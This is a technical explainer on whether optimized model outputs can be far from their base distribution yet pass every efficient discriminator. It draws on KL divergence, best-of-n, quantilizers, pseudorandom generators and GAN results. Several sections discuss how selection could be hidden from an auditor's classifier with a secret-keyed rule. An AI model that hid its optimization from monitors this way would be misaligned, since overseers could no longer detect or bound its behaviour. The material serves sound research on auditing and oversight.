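# Can optimized outputs be far from their base distribution and still pass every efficient test?

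## Selection, statistical distance and efficient tests

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could produce in reply to a prompt. A developer can optimize the outputs by drawing sixteen replies and keeping the one with the highest score, or by training the model further until high-scoring replies become common. Either way, the replies that reach a user follow a different distribution from the model's original one. The original is the *base distribution*, written $Q$, and the distribution after selection or training is the *selected distribution*, written $P$. Statistics offers several measures of how far $P$ is from $Q$, and cryptography studies which differences between two distributions a computer can find in a reasonable amount of time. $P$ may be far from $Q$ by a statistical measure even when finding the difference would take an infeasible amount of computing.

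### Why distance from the base matters

People measure this distance mostly because they know more about $Q$ than about $P$. Suppose a developer has tested the base model thoroughly and has good reason to believe that a harmful reply has probability at most $p$. Someone then optimizes the replies for helpfulness, and nobody has tested the new distribution as thoroughly. The old result bears on $P$ only if $P$ is close to $Q$ in a sense that limits how much the probability of harm can have increased.

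A standard way to make safe improvements in machine learning is to keep a new policy close to a reference policy whose risk is known. A policy here is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new policy's risk can exceed the reference policy's by no more than a margin that widens as the two policies diverge. If the reference policy is safe and the divergence is small, the new policy can't be much worse.

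Distance from the base also indicates how hard developers have optimized. They usually optimize a stand-in for what they want, such as a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, so optimizing the stand-in improves the true objective for a while and then worsens it. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* measures the amount of optimization by the divergence from the base, and reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats (a unit defined below) before the true objective began to fall.

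*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the danger with a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but someone who optimizes as hard as possible over the same heap might end up choosing the rotten one. Because the heap is the same in both cases, all of the added risk comes from how the apple is selected.

### Two measures of distance

The *total variation distance* between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event:

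$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_S\,|P(S)-Q(S)|.$$

Since "the reply is harmful" is one such event, its probability under $P$ is at most $p+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. If $p=0.001$ and the total variation distance is 0.01, the reply is harmful with probability at most 0.011 after selection.

Total variation distance also measures how well the best possible test can distinguish $P$ from $Q$. A *discriminator* receives one output and labels it "selected" or "base". Its *advantage* is the probability that it labels a sample from $P$ "selected" minus the probability that it labels a sample from $Q$ "selected". A deterministic discriminator is defined by the set $S$ of outputs it labels "selected", so its advantage is $P(S)-Q(S)$. The best advantage of any deterministic discriminator is therefore the largest such difference over all sets, which is the total variation distance. (The absolute value in the distance's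 definition doesn't change the maximum, because replacing a set with its complement flips the sign of the difference.) Randomizing the discriminator doesn't help, because its advantage is then an average of the advantages of deterministic discriminators, which can't exceed the largest of them.

The winning set contains every output with $P(x)>Q(x)$, but it may be hard to compute. *Lecture 4* (Barak, 2005) states the equivalence using a maximum over all functions from outputs to $\{0,1\}$, including those that no physical computer could evaluate. Total variation is therefore the best advantage that a test with unlimited computing power can achieve.

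*KL divergence*, or relative entropy, is an average instead of a maximum:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The logarithm at a single output measures how much more common selection has made that output. If $P$ produces it eight times as often as $Q$ does, the logarithm is 3 bits in base 2, or about 2.08 nats in base $e$ (one nat is about 1.44 bits). KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over outputs drawn from $P$, and it is infinite if $P$ can produce an output that $Q$ never does.

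By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of $\kappa$ nats implies a total variation distance of at most $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) applies this to safety. If a judge gives each reply a harm label between 0 and 1, the average label moves by at most $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$. The paper notes that the bound holds only for the prompts and context in which the KL was measured. Some of its training runs used a system prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests, and a small KL measured with that prompt does not bound the change in replies without it.

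The bound is also weak for the amounts of selection that matter in practice. At 0.02 nats it still allows harm to rise by ten percentage points, and at 2 nats it allows anything. Part of the trouble is that an average can hide a concentrated change. Take a harm with base probability one in a million, and a $P$ that produces it one time in ten and otherwise behaves exactly like $Q$. The harm has become 100,000 times as likely, yet the KL divergence is only

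$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{10^{-6}}+0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{1-10^{-6}}\approx 1.06\ \text{nats}.$$

Using KL as a penalty during training has a related problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* shows that if the stand-in's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common, some policies score arbitrarily well on the stand-in but provide no more real value than the base.

### Selection in bits

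Let $E$ be a set of outputs with probability $2^{-b}$ under the base distribution $Q$, and suppose a selector draws from $Q$ until an output lands in $E$, then keeps that one. Inside $E$ the new distribution is $P(x)=Q(x)/2^{-b}=2^b\,Q(x)$, and outside $E$ it is zero. The base-2 log of $P(x)/Q(x)$ is therefore $b$ at every output that $P$ can produce, so its average under $P$, the KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$, is exactly $b$ bits. For example, if a quarter of a model's replies open with a question, keeping only those gives a divergence of 2 bits. A divergence of 20 bits corresponds to keeping about one output in a million.

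Total variation is a poor measure of the amount of selection because it quickly approaches its maximum of 1. A test with unlimited computation can label exactly the outputs in $E$ as "selected", which gives an advantage of $1-2^{-b}$ for $b$ bits of selection. This advantage is 0.5 at one bit and 0.999 at ten, and it barely increases after that, even if selection grows to thousands of bits.

In this simple case the base guarantee weakens predictably, because no event becomes more than $2^b$ times as likely as before. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based an agent design on this fact. Her *quantilizer* ranks the actions of a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor showed that a random pick from the top 10 percent has an expected cost at most 10 times that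 of the base distribution, and a pick from the top 1 percent at most 100 times. This holds because a quantilizer chooses no action with more than $1/q$ times its base probability, as Carey proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019). This cap rules out the 100,000-fold jump above unless $q$ is tiny, and it also bounds the KL divergence, as Prinster and colleagues point out.

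If a harm has a base probability of one in a million, ten bits of such selection can raise it to at most about one in a thousand, but for twenty bits the bound exceeds one and so guarantees nothing.

### Best-of-n

The most common form of selection in practice is *best-of-n*: draw $n$ outputs from the base, score them, and keep the highest. Its KL divergence follows from a short calculation. Replace each output by its rank $u$ between 0 and 1, the share of base outputs that score no higher. If scores are continuous, so that ties never happen, ranks under $Q$ are uniform. The largest of $n$ uniform ranks has density $nu^{n-1}$, which is also the ratio of $P$ to $Q$ at that rank. Averaging its logarithm over $P$ gives

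$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\ln n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ln u]=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}\ \text{nats},$$

because the average of $\ln u$ under $P$ is $-1/n$. For $n=16$ this is $2.77-0.94=1.84$ nats, or 2.65 bits.

Best-of-16 has a smaller KL divergence from the base distribution than the 4 bits that result from keeping only the top sixteenth of outputs. With probability $(15/16)^{16}$, about 36 percent, none of the sixteen draws falls in the top sixteenth, and the selector returns a lower-ranked output.

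A test with unlimited computation achieves the best advantage by labeling an output "selected" when the same density, $nu^{n-1}$, exceeds 1. For $n=16$, this rule labels the top 17 percent of base outputs and 95 percent of selected outputs as "selected", so its advantage is the difference, 0.78.

| n | KL (nats) | KL (bits) | Best advantage on one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
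| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 0.99 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 14.43 | 0.9998 |

The last row shows OpenAI's comparison with reinforcement learning, in which a developer would need about 60,000 draws per reply to reach a KL divergence of 10 nats by best-of-n. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, the method suits small amounts of optimization.

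*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the best-of-$n$ divergence formula, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, is only an upper bound for language models, whose outputs are discrete, though many papers have quoted it as exact. Suppose a selector flips a fair coin $n$ times and keeps heads if any flip lands heads. The true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The error would matter for yes-or-no answers but is tiny for long texts. If no single reply has probability above $\delta$, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ nats, which is about 0.0005 for $n=16$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$.

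The order of $P$ and $Q$ also matters. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of $n-1-\ln n$ nats for the reversed divergence $D(Q\,\|\,P)$. At $n=16$ this is 12.2 nats, compared with 1.84 for $D(P\,\|\,Q)$, because the base often produces low-scoring outputs that best-of-16 almost never keeps. Here, "amount of selection" always means $D(P\,\|\,Q)$.

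### Estimating the distance from samples

These calculations require $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$, which often nobody can compute. Even when the base model's probabilities are known, a reply's best-of-n probability also depends on how its score ranks among all the replies the model could have written. An outside auditor may have only samples of text from the two distributions.

The usual answer is to train a classifier. Take equal numbers of samples from $P$ and $Q$, label them 1 and 0, and train a model to output the probability $C(x)$ that $x$ came from $P$. By Bayes' rule, the best possible classifier outputs

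$$C^*(x)=\frac{P(x)}{P(x)+Q(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{C^*(x)}{1-C^*(x)}=\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The left side of the second equation is the classifier's *logit*, the log-odds that most neural classifiers compute just before converting it to a probability. So the logit estimates the log density ratio. If the ideal classifier assigns an output a probability of 8/9, its logit is $\ln 8$, or 3 bits. Averaging the logit over fresh samples from $P$ estimates the KL divergence. Unequal sample sizes add a known constant to the logit, which the analyst can subtract.

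Estimating the ratio directly is also easier than estimating $P$ and $Q$ separately. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) explains that the ratio does not determine the two densities, so estimating both means learning more than the task needs. Statisticians use direct ratio estimation for models that they can simulate but whose likelihoods they cannot compute, as in *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026). In particle physics, *Systematic Evaluation of Generative Machine Learning Capability to Simulate Distributions of Observables* (2023) applies it with a simple neural network.

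*Your copula is a classifier in disguise* (2024) states that the identity requires $Q$ to give positive probability to everything that $P$ can produce. A bigger limitation is that the identity holds for the *best possible* classifier, which a trained network of limited size may not match. In the best-of-16 example, a test that can rank outputs by score achieves the advantage of 0.78. A classifier that cannot reproduce the score will do worse, and its logits will be closer to zero than the true log ratios. An imperfect classifier can still certify some divergence, though perhaps far less than the true amount.

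### What an efficient test can detect

Cryptographers make the idea of a limited test precise using a *security parameter* $\lambda$, which sets the length of keys, and study what happens as $\lambda$ grows. A test is *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $\lambda$, such as $\lambda^3$. A quantity is *negligible* if it eventually falls below $1/\lambda^c$ for every constant $c$. For example, $2^{-\lambda}$ is negligible, but $1/\lambda^{10}$ is not.

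Two families of distributions $P_\lambda$ and $Q_\lambda$ are *computationally indistinguishable* if every efficient discriminator $A$ has negligible advantage:

$$\big|\Pr[A(P_\lambda)=1]-\Pr[A(Q_\lambda)=1]\big|\le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

This definition is the same as that of total variation, but with a smaller class of tests, so distributions that are close in total variation are also computationally indistinguishable. *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability* (Goldreich, 1990) explains that the converse fails if pseudorandom generators (defined below) exist.

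If no efficient discriminator can tell $P$ from $Q$ using one sample, none can do so using polynomially many, provided that an efficient program can sample from both distributions. Suppose we replace samples from $P$ with samples from $Q$ one at a time. A discriminator that distinguishes the first batch from the last must also distinguish the batches before and after at least one replacement, and an efficient test could use that difference to tell $P$ from $Q$ with a single sample. The advantage with $k$ samples is therefore at most $k$ times the best advantage efficient tests have with one, which is still negligible when $k$ is polynomial and the single-sample advantage is negligible.

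A real language model has a fixed size and no parameter that tends to infinity. For such cases Barak gives a concrete definition, in which two distributions are $(T,\varepsilon)$-indistinguishable if no circuit with at most $T$ gates can distinguish them with an advantage above $\varepsilon$. A claim that a given classifier could not detect some selection is of this kind, and its strength depends on $T$ and $\varepsilon$.

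Cryptographers build indistinguishable distributions from a few basic objects. A *one-way function* is easy to compute and hard to invert on average. Multiplying two large primes is the familiar candidate, since nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the factors. Formally, $f$ is computable in polynomial time, and for every efficient $A$ and a random $x$ of $\lambda$ bits,

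$$\Pr\big[f(A(f(x)))=f(x)\big]\le\mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

A *pseudorandom generator* is an efficient algorithm $G$ that stretches a random seed of $\lambda$ bits into a longer string of $m$ bits that no efficient test can tell from random. Writing $U_k$ for $k$ uniformly random bits,

$$\big|\Pr[A(G(U_\lambda))=1]-\Pr[A(U_m)=1]\big|\le\mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

One candidate is the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which repeatedly squares a starting number modulo a large product of two primes and outputs the last bit each time. Barak ties its security to the difficulty of factoring, and also shows that a generator whose output is one bit longer than its input can be used to build one that adds any polynomial number of bits. Candidates can fail, as when researchers found several weaknesses in RC4, a generator that Wi-Fi and web encryption had relied on.

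A *pseudorandom function* is a keyed function $F_k$ that behaves like a random function towards anyone without the key. A truly random function $R$ is an enormous table with an independent random entry for every input, far too big to store. $F_k$ replaces the table with a short key, and an efficient test that may query the function at any inputs it likes still cannot tell which one it has:

$$\big|\Pr[A^{F_k}=1]-\Pr[A^{R}=1]\big|\le\mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

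The superscript denotes the function that $A$ can query. A selector could use such a function to decide which outputs are acceptable, by a rule that looks random to everyone else.

One-way functions, pseudorandom generators and pseudorandom functions either all exist or none do. Nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would also show that P does not equal NP. Most cryptographers believe they exist, and much deployed encryption depends on their being right.

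### The question and three views of it

Suppose an optimizer has moved a model's outputs by many bits, and an auditor trains a discriminator on samples from $P$ and $Q$ and finds that it has no advantage. How much has the auditor learned about $P$?

One view is that an auditor learns little about the amount of selection when a discriminator can't tell optimized outputs from base outputs. A selector with a secret key can choose outputs by a rule that looks random to every efficient test without the key, so the discriminator can fail even when the selection is large.

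Others accept the cryptography but don't see it as cause for alarm. Any efficient program that can measure how often replies are harmful is itself a discriminator, so if $P$ and $Q$ are indistinguishable, the measured rate must be almost the same under both. The same is true of every other quantity that an efficient program can measure.

Another view is that selection should be bounded from the sampling process rather than from the outputs. Whoever runs that process can do this without training a discriminator, either by counting the draws or by fixing the fraction $q$ in advance, as a quantilizer does.

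The three positions are mathematically compatible. Their proponents disagree about how much divergence a trained classifier can certify in practice, and whether ordinary optimization ever produces hidden selection without being designed to.

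## The case that outputs can be far from the base and pass every efficient test

When a discriminator has no advantage, either nobody selected the outputs or somebody selected them in a way the discriminator can't detect. The discriminator's failure is weak evidence about the amount of selection only if the second case can occur with many bits of selection and against the best discriminator anyone could feasibly run. A pseudorandom generator is the simplest example of the second case, with random bits in place of text.

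### A 128-bit seed and a 256-bit output

Let $Q$ be the uniform distribution on 256-bit strings, and let $G$ be a pseudorandom generator that stretches a 128-bit seed into a 256-bit string. Let $P$ be the distribution of $G(s)$ when the seed $s$ is random. There are $2^{128}$ seeds, so at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{256}$ possible strings can occur under $P$.

Let $S$ be the set of strings that $G$ can produce. Then $P(S)=1$, while $Q(S)\le 2^{128}/2^{256}$, so

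$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\ge 1-2^{-128}.$$

The KL divergence is just as easy to bound. Every string has base probability $2^{-256}$, which gives

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{2^{-256}}=256-H(P),$$

where $H(P)=-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$ is the entropy of $P$, a measure in bits of how much randomness an output contains. A fixed function can't add randomness to its input, so $H(P)$ is at most 128 and the divergence is at least 128 bits. It is exactly 128 if no two seeds give the same string. The reversed divergence $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ is infinite, because $Q$ produces strings that $P$ never does.

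Drawing uniform strings and discarding those outside $S$ would take at least $2^{128}$ draws on average for each string kept, which is far beyond any computer, but a single evaluation of $G$ produces a string in $S$.

Given a string $y$, a test can achieve the full advantage by trying every seed $s$ and answering "selected" if $G(s)=y$ for one of them. University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023), a set of lecture notes on computational complexity, points out that this takes time exponential in the seed length, and that designers of generators aim to rule out any test substantially better than brute-force search. A brute-force test that tries only $2^{80}$ seeds, about $10^{24}$, finds the right one with probability about $2^{-48}$, so its advantage is about four in a thousand trillion.

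If no efficient test has a noticeable advantage, the outputs have no regularity that an efficient program could check for. The University of Ottawa notes give two examples: no single bit is substantially biased, and no pair of bits is substantially correlated. The same reasoning applies to file compression. Each output of $G$ can be described by 128 bits plus the code of $G$, but almost no uniform string has such a short description, so an efficient compressor that found these descriptions would be a discriminator.

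The divergence can also be much larger than 128 bits. Feeding part of a generator's output back in as a new seed produces more bits. If tests of a given size have advantage at most $\varepsilon$ against one round, slightly smaller tests have advantage at most $d\varepsilon$ against $d$ rounds. Stretching the same 128-bit seed to a million bits gives a divergence from uniform of at least 999,872 bits.

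An auditor who estimated the divergence with an efficient classifier would get a badly wrong answer. If no two seeds give the same output, the log density ratio at every output of $G$ is exactly 128 bits, and the ideal classifier's logit would equal that ratio. An efficient classifier can do essentially no better than assign probability one half to every string, which gives an estimate of zero.

### Goldreich's equivalence

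All of this assumes that $G$ exists. One might hope that large hidden differences also arise in some other way, or that they never arise even though generators exist. In his 1990 note, Goldreich proved that neither is possible. Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if there are two distributions $X$ and $Y$ such that

- an efficient program can sample from each of them,
- the sum $\sum_x|X(x)-Y(x)|$, which is twice the total variation distance, stays above $1/\lambda^c$ for some constant $c$, and
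- no efficient test can tell them apart with more than negligible advantage.

One direction generalizes the example above. Let $X$ be the generator's output and $Y$ be a uniformly random string of the same length. Even if the generator adds only one bit to its seed, at most half of all strings can be outputs, so the total variation distance is at least one half.

The other direction starts from any such pair and builds a generator. The initial distance could be small, so the proof first makes it large by repetition. Let $\bar X$ consist of $\lambda^{2c+1}$ independent samples from $X$, and $\bar Y$ of the same number from $Y$. A test with unlimited computation can count how many samples fall in the set where $X$ is more likely than $Y$. Suppose that set has probability 0.505 under $X$ and 0.495 under $Y$, so the total variation distance is 0.01. Out of 100,000 samples, about 50,500 fall in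 the set under $X$ and 49,500 under $Y$, with a standard deviation of about 158. A test that puts the cutoff at 50,000 is wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time.

Efficient tests gain much less from extra samples. The *hybrid argument*, the sample-by-sample replacement described earlier, limits their advantage on $k$ samples to at most $k$ times the best single-sample advantage. It converts a $k$-sample test into a test of a single string, which has to generate the other $k-1$ samples itself. This is why the theorem requires both distributions to be efficiently samplable.

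If the best single-sample advantage of any efficient test is $2^{-60}$, its advantage on 100,000 samples is at most about $2^{-43}$, while the unlimited test in the example is already almost perfect. Multiplying by $k$ gives only an upper bound. According to *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration* (2024), the exact performance of efficient tests on $k$ samples is more complicated and less understood than the unlimited case, where the total variation distance between the batches determines the answer.

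The next step converts distance into entropy. Define two labelled distributions:

$$F=\begin{cases}(0,\bar X)&\text{with probability }1/2\\(1,\bar Y)&\text{with probability }1/2\end{cases}\qquad D=\begin{cases}(B,\bar X)&\text{with probability }1/2\\(B,\bar Y)&\text{with probability }1/2\end{cases}$$

where $B$ is a fresh fair coin. In $F$ the label is always correct, and in $D$ it is random. A test that could tell $F$ from $D$ would have to notice whether labels match their batches, and so could tell $\bar X$ from $\bar Y$. No efficient test can do that. But $D$ has almost one full bit more entropy than $F$. In $D$ the label is independent of the batch and adds one bit, whereas in $F$ the batch almost determines the label, because $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$ hardly overlap.

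$F$ therefore has *false entropy*: it is indistinguishable from another efficiently samplable distribution that has more entropy than it does. Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby had already shown how to turn false entropy into a generator, and Goldreich includes a sketch of their argument. Suppose the program that samples $F$ uses $t$ random bits and $F$ has entropy $e$. Once the output is known, about $t-e$ bits of randomness remain in the program's random choices. The construction has four steps:

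1. Run the sampler $m$ times and keep all the outputs.
2. Apply a random hash function to the random bits used in these runs, and append slightly fewer than $m(t-e)$ bits of the result. These extra bits are almost uniform even given the outputs.
3. By indistinguishability, the whole string looks like $m$ samples from $D$ followed by uniform bits. That distribution has more entropy than the number of random bits spent so far, because each sample from $D$ adds a little more than $e$. With enough repetitions this gain exceeds what the hashing loses.
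4. Hash once more to spread the apparent entropy evenly. The result looks uniform and is longer than the random input that produced it, which makes the whole procedure a pseudorandom generator.

Rejecting the first view in principle means believing that a good enough efficient classifier will always detect a large difference between two distributions that programs can sample. If that is true, the equivalence implies that there are no pseudorandom generators, hence no one-way functions, and most of modern cryptography is insecure.

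It doesn't follow that any particular $P$ and $Q$ are hard to tell apart. For example, best-of-16 with a public, quickly computed score is far from the base, and anyone who runs the scorer can detect it with an advantage of 0.78. Hiding selection in a language model's outputs also takes a further construction, because real text is not a string of uniform bits.

### Stored information and second samples

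An "efficient test" can mean either one algorithm that works for all input lengths or a family of circuits, one for each length. A circuit can contain information that no algorithm could compute quickly, as long as the information is short. Goldreich and Meyer (1996) showed how much this difference can matter in *Computational Indistinguishability*, without relying on any unproven assumption.

There is a distribution $R_n$ on $n$-bit strings that no efficient algorithm can tell from uniform with one sample, although $R_n$ contains only a few different strings. Two strings are enough to fool a single test $M$, one that $M$ accepts and one that it rejects. If $M$ accepts 30 percent of uniform strings, a distribution that produces the accepted string with probability 0.3 and the rejected one with probability 0.7 fools it. $M$ accepts samples from this distribution 30 percent of the time, so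 its advantage is zero.

Given $t$ tests, we can represent each string by the list of probabilities with which the tests accept it. The uniform distribution corresponds to the average of these lists. By Carathéodory's theorem, some weighted average of only $t+1$ of the lists equals the same point. The corresponding $t+1$ strings, sampled with those weights, fool all $t$ tests exactly. If we order all efficient algorithms and use the first $t$ as the tests, letting $t$ grow without bound with $n$, however slowly, then every algorithm is eventually included and has zero advantage from then on.

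A small circuit can still recognize $R_n$ by storing the $t+1$ strings and checking whether its input is one of them. An algorithm that gets two samples can also succeed by answering "selected" when they are identical, because two samples from $R_n$ match with probability at least $1/(t+1)$, while two uniform strings almost never do.

| | Goldreich and Meyer's distribution | Output of a secure generator |
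|---|---|---|
| Efficient algorithm, one sample | Zero advantage for large $n$ | Negligible advantage |
| Efficient algorithm, two samples | Noticeable advantage | Negligible advantage |
| Polynomial-size circuit | Advantage near 1 | Negligible advantage |
| Unlimited test | Advantage near 1 | Advantage near 1 |
| Time to produce a sample | More than exponential | Polynomial |

The right-hand column assumes a generator that is secure against circuits as well as algorithms. This assumption is the relevant one for a trained discriminator because its weights store information extracted from samples during training. If $P$ had only ten different outputs, a network would see them repeatedly and could memorize them. With a generator that has $2^{128}$ equally likely outputs, an auditor would need around $2^{64}$ samples, or about $10^{19}$, before expecting to see a repeat.

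Goldreich and Meyer also explain why their distribution takes so long to construct. By Goldreich's earlier theorem, if a polynomial-time program could sample from a distribution like theirs, one-way functions would exist. Large hidden differences in outputs that computers produce in practice therefore always depend on cryptography.

### Neural networks as discriminators

Trained discriminators are most familiar from *generative adversarial networks* (GANs). A GAN has a generator network, which turns random numbers into samples such as images, and a discriminator network, which learns to tell those samples from real data. The generator is trained to fool the discriminator. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under a cryptographic assumption, a generator can fool every discriminator of reasonable size without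 having learned the real distribution.

They measure distance with the *Wasserstein distance*,

$$W_1(P,Q)=\max_{\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le 1}\big(\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le 1$ means that moving the input by some distance changes $f$ by at most that distance. Equivalently, it is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn $P$ into $Q$. If every output shifts by a hair, total variation can jump to 1 while the Wasserstein distance stays tiny. A large Wasserstein distance therefore can't come from imperceptible changes to each output.

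The assumption is that *local* pseudorandom generators exist. In a local generator, each output bit depends on a constant number of seed bits, such as five, no matter how long the seed is. Chen and colleagues need one that stretches $m$ bits to at least $m^c$ bits for some $c>1$ and that fools all polynomial-size circuits. Given such a generator, they prove that there are networks with these properties:

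- The generator network takes Gaussian random numbers as input, and has constant depth and polynomial size.
- Its output is at least a constant Wasserstein distance from the target distribution.
- No discriminator built from ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) can tell the two apart, even if its depth, size and Lipschitz constant are any polynomial.

The target can be any distribution that a suitable constant-depth network produces from uniform random numbers, as long as it is "diverse", meaning that no distribution on $2^m$ points is close to it. When the target is uniform random bits, the result is stronger, and a constant-size network computes each output bit.

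The construction groups the bits of the local generator and treats each group as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. The resulting numbers look uniform and are fed into the same network that defines the target. Finally, the construction replaces the random input bits with Gaussian numbers passed through a steep ramp, which sends almost every number to $+1$ or $-1$.

Before that adjustment, the seed has only $2^m$ values, so the network has at most $2^m$ different outputs, and its output distribution must be far from a diverse target. The adjustment moves the distribution very little, so it stays far. For the other half of the proof, suppose some polynomial-size discriminator gave the two distributions noticeably different average scores. Then the share of scores above some cutoff would also differ noticeably. A polynomial-size circuit can check whether a score exceeds that cutoff,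 so it would break the local generator.

An ordinary generator would also produce bits that fool every such discriminator, but implementing an arbitrary circuit as a network can make its Lipschitz constant exponential in its depth. The generator would then come from a more powerful class than the discriminators, and its success would be less surprising. Chen and colleagues therefore use a local generator, which can be much simpler than the discriminators it fools.

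They think natural GAN training is quite unlikely ever to produce this particular generator.

### An experiment with a 50-bit seed

Chen and colleagues also tried the construction on a small scale. They used a candidate local generator that Goldreich proposed. For each output bit it picks five random seed positions, which are public, and applies a fixed rule to the bits there. Their rule, Tri-Sum-And (TSA), is

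$$x_1\oplus x_2\oplus x_3\oplus(x_4\wedge x_5),$$

where $\oplus$ is addition without carrying and $\wedge$ is "and". For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the first three add to 0 and the last two give 1, so the output bit is 1.

The generator stretched 50 bits to 200, and the target was 200 uniform bits, so the divergence is at least 150 bits. Most uniform strings also differ from every output in many positions. At most about $2^{144.4}$ strings lie within 40 bit flips of a given string, so at most about $2^{194.4}$ strings, or 2 percent of all 200-bit strings, lie that close to any of the $2^{50}$ outputs. At least about 98 percent of uniform strings therefore differ from every output in more than 40 positions.

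The team trained four discriminators with one, two, three or four hidden layers, each layer 200 units wide. They tracked a test loss that is zero for a discriminator that always answers one half and negative for a useful one. The loss stayed above zero throughout training for all four networks, so none did better than always answering one half.

That is good evidence that networks of this size, trained in the usual way, don't detect the difference, but it can't show that no efficient test does. Larger networks, other training methods or more data might succeed, and a 50-bit seed is short enough to search by brute force, since $2^{50}$ is about $10^{15}$.

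*Revisiting the Concrete Security of Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generator* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a much faster attack on the same five-bit rule. The attack guesses some of the seed bits, which makes enough of the equations for the output bits linear to solve for the rest. If the seed has $n$ bits and the output has $n^s$, the number of guesses grows roughly as $2^{n^{2-s}/4}$. For a 50-bit seed and a 200-bit output, $n^{2-s}=50^2/200=12.5$, so the formula gives about nine guesses. This estimate is asymptotic and so isn't reliable at this size, but a program that knows the seed positions could almost certainly break the toy generator quickly.

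The experiment therefore differs slightly from the theorem in that an efficient test exists, but four trained networks failed to find it. That failure matters for an auditor who relies on training, but it doesn't show that an auditor who knows how the outputs were made would also fail.

### How secure local generators are

The theorem needs local generators that resist every efficient test at large seed lengths, and researchers have been attacking Goldreich's candidate for over two decades. *On the Concrete Security of Goldreich’s Pseudorandom Generator*, by Couteau, Dupin and colleagues, reviews the results. Rules with three or four input bits fail once the output is more than 4 or 24 times the seed length, respectively, so the stretch Chen and colleagues require needs at least five input bits.

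With five bits and TSA, two broad classes of attack provably fail if the output is shorter than about $n^{1.5}$ bits. One class adds up a subset of the output bits and looks for a bias, and the other is a powerful family of methods based on semidefinite programming. Methods from the second class break the generator when the output is slightly longer than $n^{1.5}$ bits. A different kind of attack could still work on shorter outputs.

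The generators are less secure in practice than first estimated. Couteau and colleagues proposed parameters that they expected to take about $2^{128}$ operations to break, but Yang and colleagues broke all of them in at most about $2^{78}$ operations. One parameter set had a 4,096-bit seed and an output of about 48,000 bits. Yang and colleagues recommend more complex rules where users need both high security and high stretch, but they consider the generators' theoretical importance unaffected.

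Security also depends on the details of the construction. Oliveira, Santhanam and Tell (2018) argue in *Expander-Based Cryptography Meets Natural Proofs* that a poor choice of which seed positions feed each output bit might compromise security in some settings. In an abstract published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2024), cryptanalysts report efficient attacks on a family of more complex rules and conclude that two properties designers had traditionally relied on are not enough to guarantee pseudorandomness.

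Chen and colleagues' proof that very simple networks can fool all reasonable discriminators assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist. If they don't, the broader claim still holds as long as some other pseudorandom generator exists, because a polynomial-size neural discriminator is one kind of efficient test.

### Why nobody can prove it outright

A stronger result would prove, without assumptions, that no network of a given size can detect a particular generator's output. A second theorem by Chen and colleagues shows why such a proof is out of reach even for modest networks.

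The theorem concerns *threshold circuits*, whose gates output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds some value, much like neurons in a network. Suppose someone constructed an explicit generator that stretches $m$ random numbers to about $m\log m$, and proved that no constant-depth ReLU network of slightly more than linear size can distinguish its output from uniform. Then there would be an explicit function that small constant-depth threshold circuits cannot compute, even on average.

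The function is the question of whether a string $x$ is a possible output of the generator. To see why it would be hard, consider a version of the generator that turns $m$ bits into $d$ bits, and pick $x$ from the generator half the time and uniformly otherwise. A circuit that answered correctly much more than half the time would be a good discriminator. More exactly, if no circuit of the given size has advantage above $\alpha$, then none answers correctly with probability above

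$$\frac12+\frac{\alpha}{2}+2^{m-d-1}.$$

The last term allows for uniform strings that happen to be possible outputs. The question is also in NP, because anyone who has the seed can quickly confirm a yes answer.

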